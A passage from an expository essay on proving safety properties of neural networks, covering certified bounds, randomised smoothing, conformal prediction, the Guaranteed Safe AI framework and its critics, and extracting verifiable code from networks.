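The second proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than the first and loses under five percentage points. The third loses far more. The weights contain small irregularities that the explanation does not cover. These mostly cancel in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination.

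The explanation is outside the trusted base, like the learned proposals described earlier. Gross and colleagues prove that their calculation gives a valid lower limit for any weights, so a wrong explanation can only make the limit too low to be useful.

Later papers have pursued this idea, including two that *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites. One of them, by Wu and colleagues, found that a more detailed explanation of networks trained on algebraic operations gave a tighter limit for the same length of proof. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to replace the hand-written explanation with a crosscoder, a network trained to describe the activity of many layers with one list of features. If εₗ is the largest possible error of this description at layer l, and the layer can magnify earlier errors by a factor of at most Kₗ, then

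εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + (new error at layer l).

If each layer can double the errors from earlier layers and adds 0.1 of its own, the limit on the total error after ten layers is 0.1 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 102. In the main experiments, which used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the limits were informative for a single layer but not for the whole model.

### Certificates from random noise

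Randomised smoothing gives up on analysing the network's interior. It builds a new classifier g from an existing classifier f. To classify x, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, runs f on many noisy copies and returns the most common class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if f returns the winning class with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B, then g gives the same answer for every input within the distance

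R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p, and distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes. If we know only that the other classes share the remaining probability, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

To see why, suppose an attacker moves the input by a distance r, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Of all regions that contain a share p_A of the original cloud, the one that loses the most from this shift is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. Its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R.

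Nobody knows p_A exactly, so the developer estimates a lower bound on it from samples. The table shows the largest possible radius for σ = 0.25 at 99.9% confidence, when every noisy copy receives the same class.

| Noisy copies | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.09 |

This works for a network of any size or design. The trusted base contains the theorem, the sampling program and its source of random numbers, but no learned part, since a bad f only makes the radius smaller.

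However, the guarantee applies to g, which needs thousands of runs of f for one answer, and each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong at this confidence level. More noise allows a larger radius but also hides details that f needs. The same radius also covers a smaller change per pixel as images grow. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, a radius of 0.95 covers changes of about 4/255 in every value at once. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, it covers about 0.6/255.

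Text needs a different kind of noise, such as deleting random words, and a different formula. It also needs a different way to count votes, because two long answers are rarely identical and a program has to decide which ones mean the same thing. If a language model makes that decision, the trusted base includes a learned model.

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) estimates the probability that a random change to a language model's input alters its answer. The method samples changed inputs and does not need access to the model's weights. Unlike smoothing, it does not rule out that a specially chosen change could alter the answer.

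### Guarantees calibrated on examples

Conformal prediction also treats the model as a black box, but its guarantee concerns correct answers. Suppose a language model assigns a probability to each option of a multiple-choice question. Engineers take 99 questions with known answers and record the probability the model gave to each correct option. If the tenth lowest of these probabilities is 0.15, then on new questions they keep every option with a probability of at least 0.15.

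If a new question comes from the same source, its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at most a 10% chance of falling below the tenth lowest value, so the options kept include the correct one at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor model, which will keep more options.

The 90% is an average over questions. If one question in ten concerns drug doses, the rule could fail on all of those and still meet its guarantee. An attacker who writes the questions breaks the assumption that they come from the same source as the calibration questions. The trusted base therefore includes the claim that future questions will resemble the calibration questions, and the process that labelled the correct answers.

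Engineers can combine conformal prediction with exact analysis. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) first compute a set that provably contains every output of a physical system, given a limit on the noise. That set is larger than necessary, so they use a transformer to produce a smaller one. The smaller set is not proven to contain every output, so conformal prediction is used to give a statistical guarantee instead.

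*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes a test that uses only sampled outputs from a language model to decide, with a chosen confidence, whether the model's output distribution is within ε of some weighted automaton's. A weighted automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves among a finite number of states and computes a weight for the string. Engineers can then analyse the automaton, which is simpler than the model. If ε limits the difference in probability for every set of strings, and the automaton never produces an unsafe one, the model produces an unsafe string with probability at most ε, which at ε = 1% still allows 10,000 unsafe answers in a million.

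### A world model, a specification and a verifier

None of these methods defines "unsafe". The properties proved for GPT-2 concern stable tokens and matching features, and because of the embedding gap, even these do not reliably correspond to what sentences mean. Harm usually depends on what happens after the model answers.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a framework for this problem. It has three parts, as Zac Hatfield-Dodds summarises it in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may limit the probability of harm rather than rule harm out. The framework also allows some weaker methods, such as procedures that estimate this probability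 with a known rate of convergence.

The AI is outside the trusted base, which consists of the world model, the specification and the verifier or proof checker. If the world model is a trained network, the guarantee depends on a learned component.

By 2026, engineers had all three parts for small control systems such as the drone benchmark, whose world model is a trained network. No one is close to having them for a general-purpose assistant. Verifiers cannot yet handle all of GPT-2, and the world model would have to cover the people, computers and institutions that the assistant's answers affect.

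Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that this second gap will not close soon, because formal proofs need fully specified rules and physics, chemistry and biology lack a complete set. Dickson therefore advises extreme scepticism towards claims that formal verification will give strong near-term guarantees against major AI threats. Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent their time analysing specific threats.

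A simple calculation supports this objection. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of a disaster is at most one in a million according to the world model, and there is a 1% chance that the model has left out something important. The total risk can then be as high as 1.0001%, and improving the proof would hardly change it.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the framework's authors, answers both critics. Other supporters accept most of Dickson's specific points but reach a different conclusion. They expect AI systems to attack infrastructure, on their own or for human users, and they think testing cannot protect against an adversary who searches for untested cases. They also expect AI to make formal modelling much easier, and its recent progress in mathematics supports this.

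Gödel's completeness theorem shows that whatever follows from a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Some supporters also appeal to this theorem, which they take to mean that every safety property a system has must have a proof. But such a proof needs axioms that already describe the system and its surroundings, and Dickson doubts anyone can write these down. The proof may also be far too long to find or check.

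A better reply is that a world model does not have to be exact. Like a relaxation, it can include everything that might really happen, plus some things that could not. An engineer does not need to predict a robot arm's exact path to prove that it stays inside its cage, provided that the assumed limits on its speed and strength are correct. The same approach fails for an assistant that talks to people, because a model that includes everything a reader might do with an answer will also include harmful uses, so the answer cannot be proved safe. The framework therefore looks most promising for machines with a limited set of actions and well-understood physics.

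### Extracting what a network has learned

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes that people never deploy the most powerful networks and instead use them to discover algorithms. AI would then write those algorithms as ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets a specification. Tegmark calls this vericoding. He argues that if someone found a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, we would ask for the code and verify it rather than put that person at the controls.

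The trusted base then has no learned part. It consists of the human-written specification, the proof checker (which can be as short as 300 lines of Python), and the software and hardware that run the code. Tegmark reports that language models wrote both code and proof for 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verified programs. When people supplied the code and the model only had to prove it correct, the success rate was 96%, up from 68% a year earlier. Claude's later proofs about polygon intersection and open-source libraries suggest that these rates are already out of date.

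It is less certain how much of a network's knowledge people can extract this way. Tegmark conjectures that the share grows with intelligence, because a more capable system can better analyse what it knows. Extraction makes the proof easier only if the new code has a structure that a proof can use, as the algorithm for finding the largest of four numbers does. Copying a network's weights into Lean would leave the proof as hard as before.

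The need for a specification also limits what extraction can achieve. People can state what the code must do for a sorting program, a cryptographic protocol or a rocket with known equations of motion. A pedestrian detector or a chatbot would still lack such a specification after extraction.
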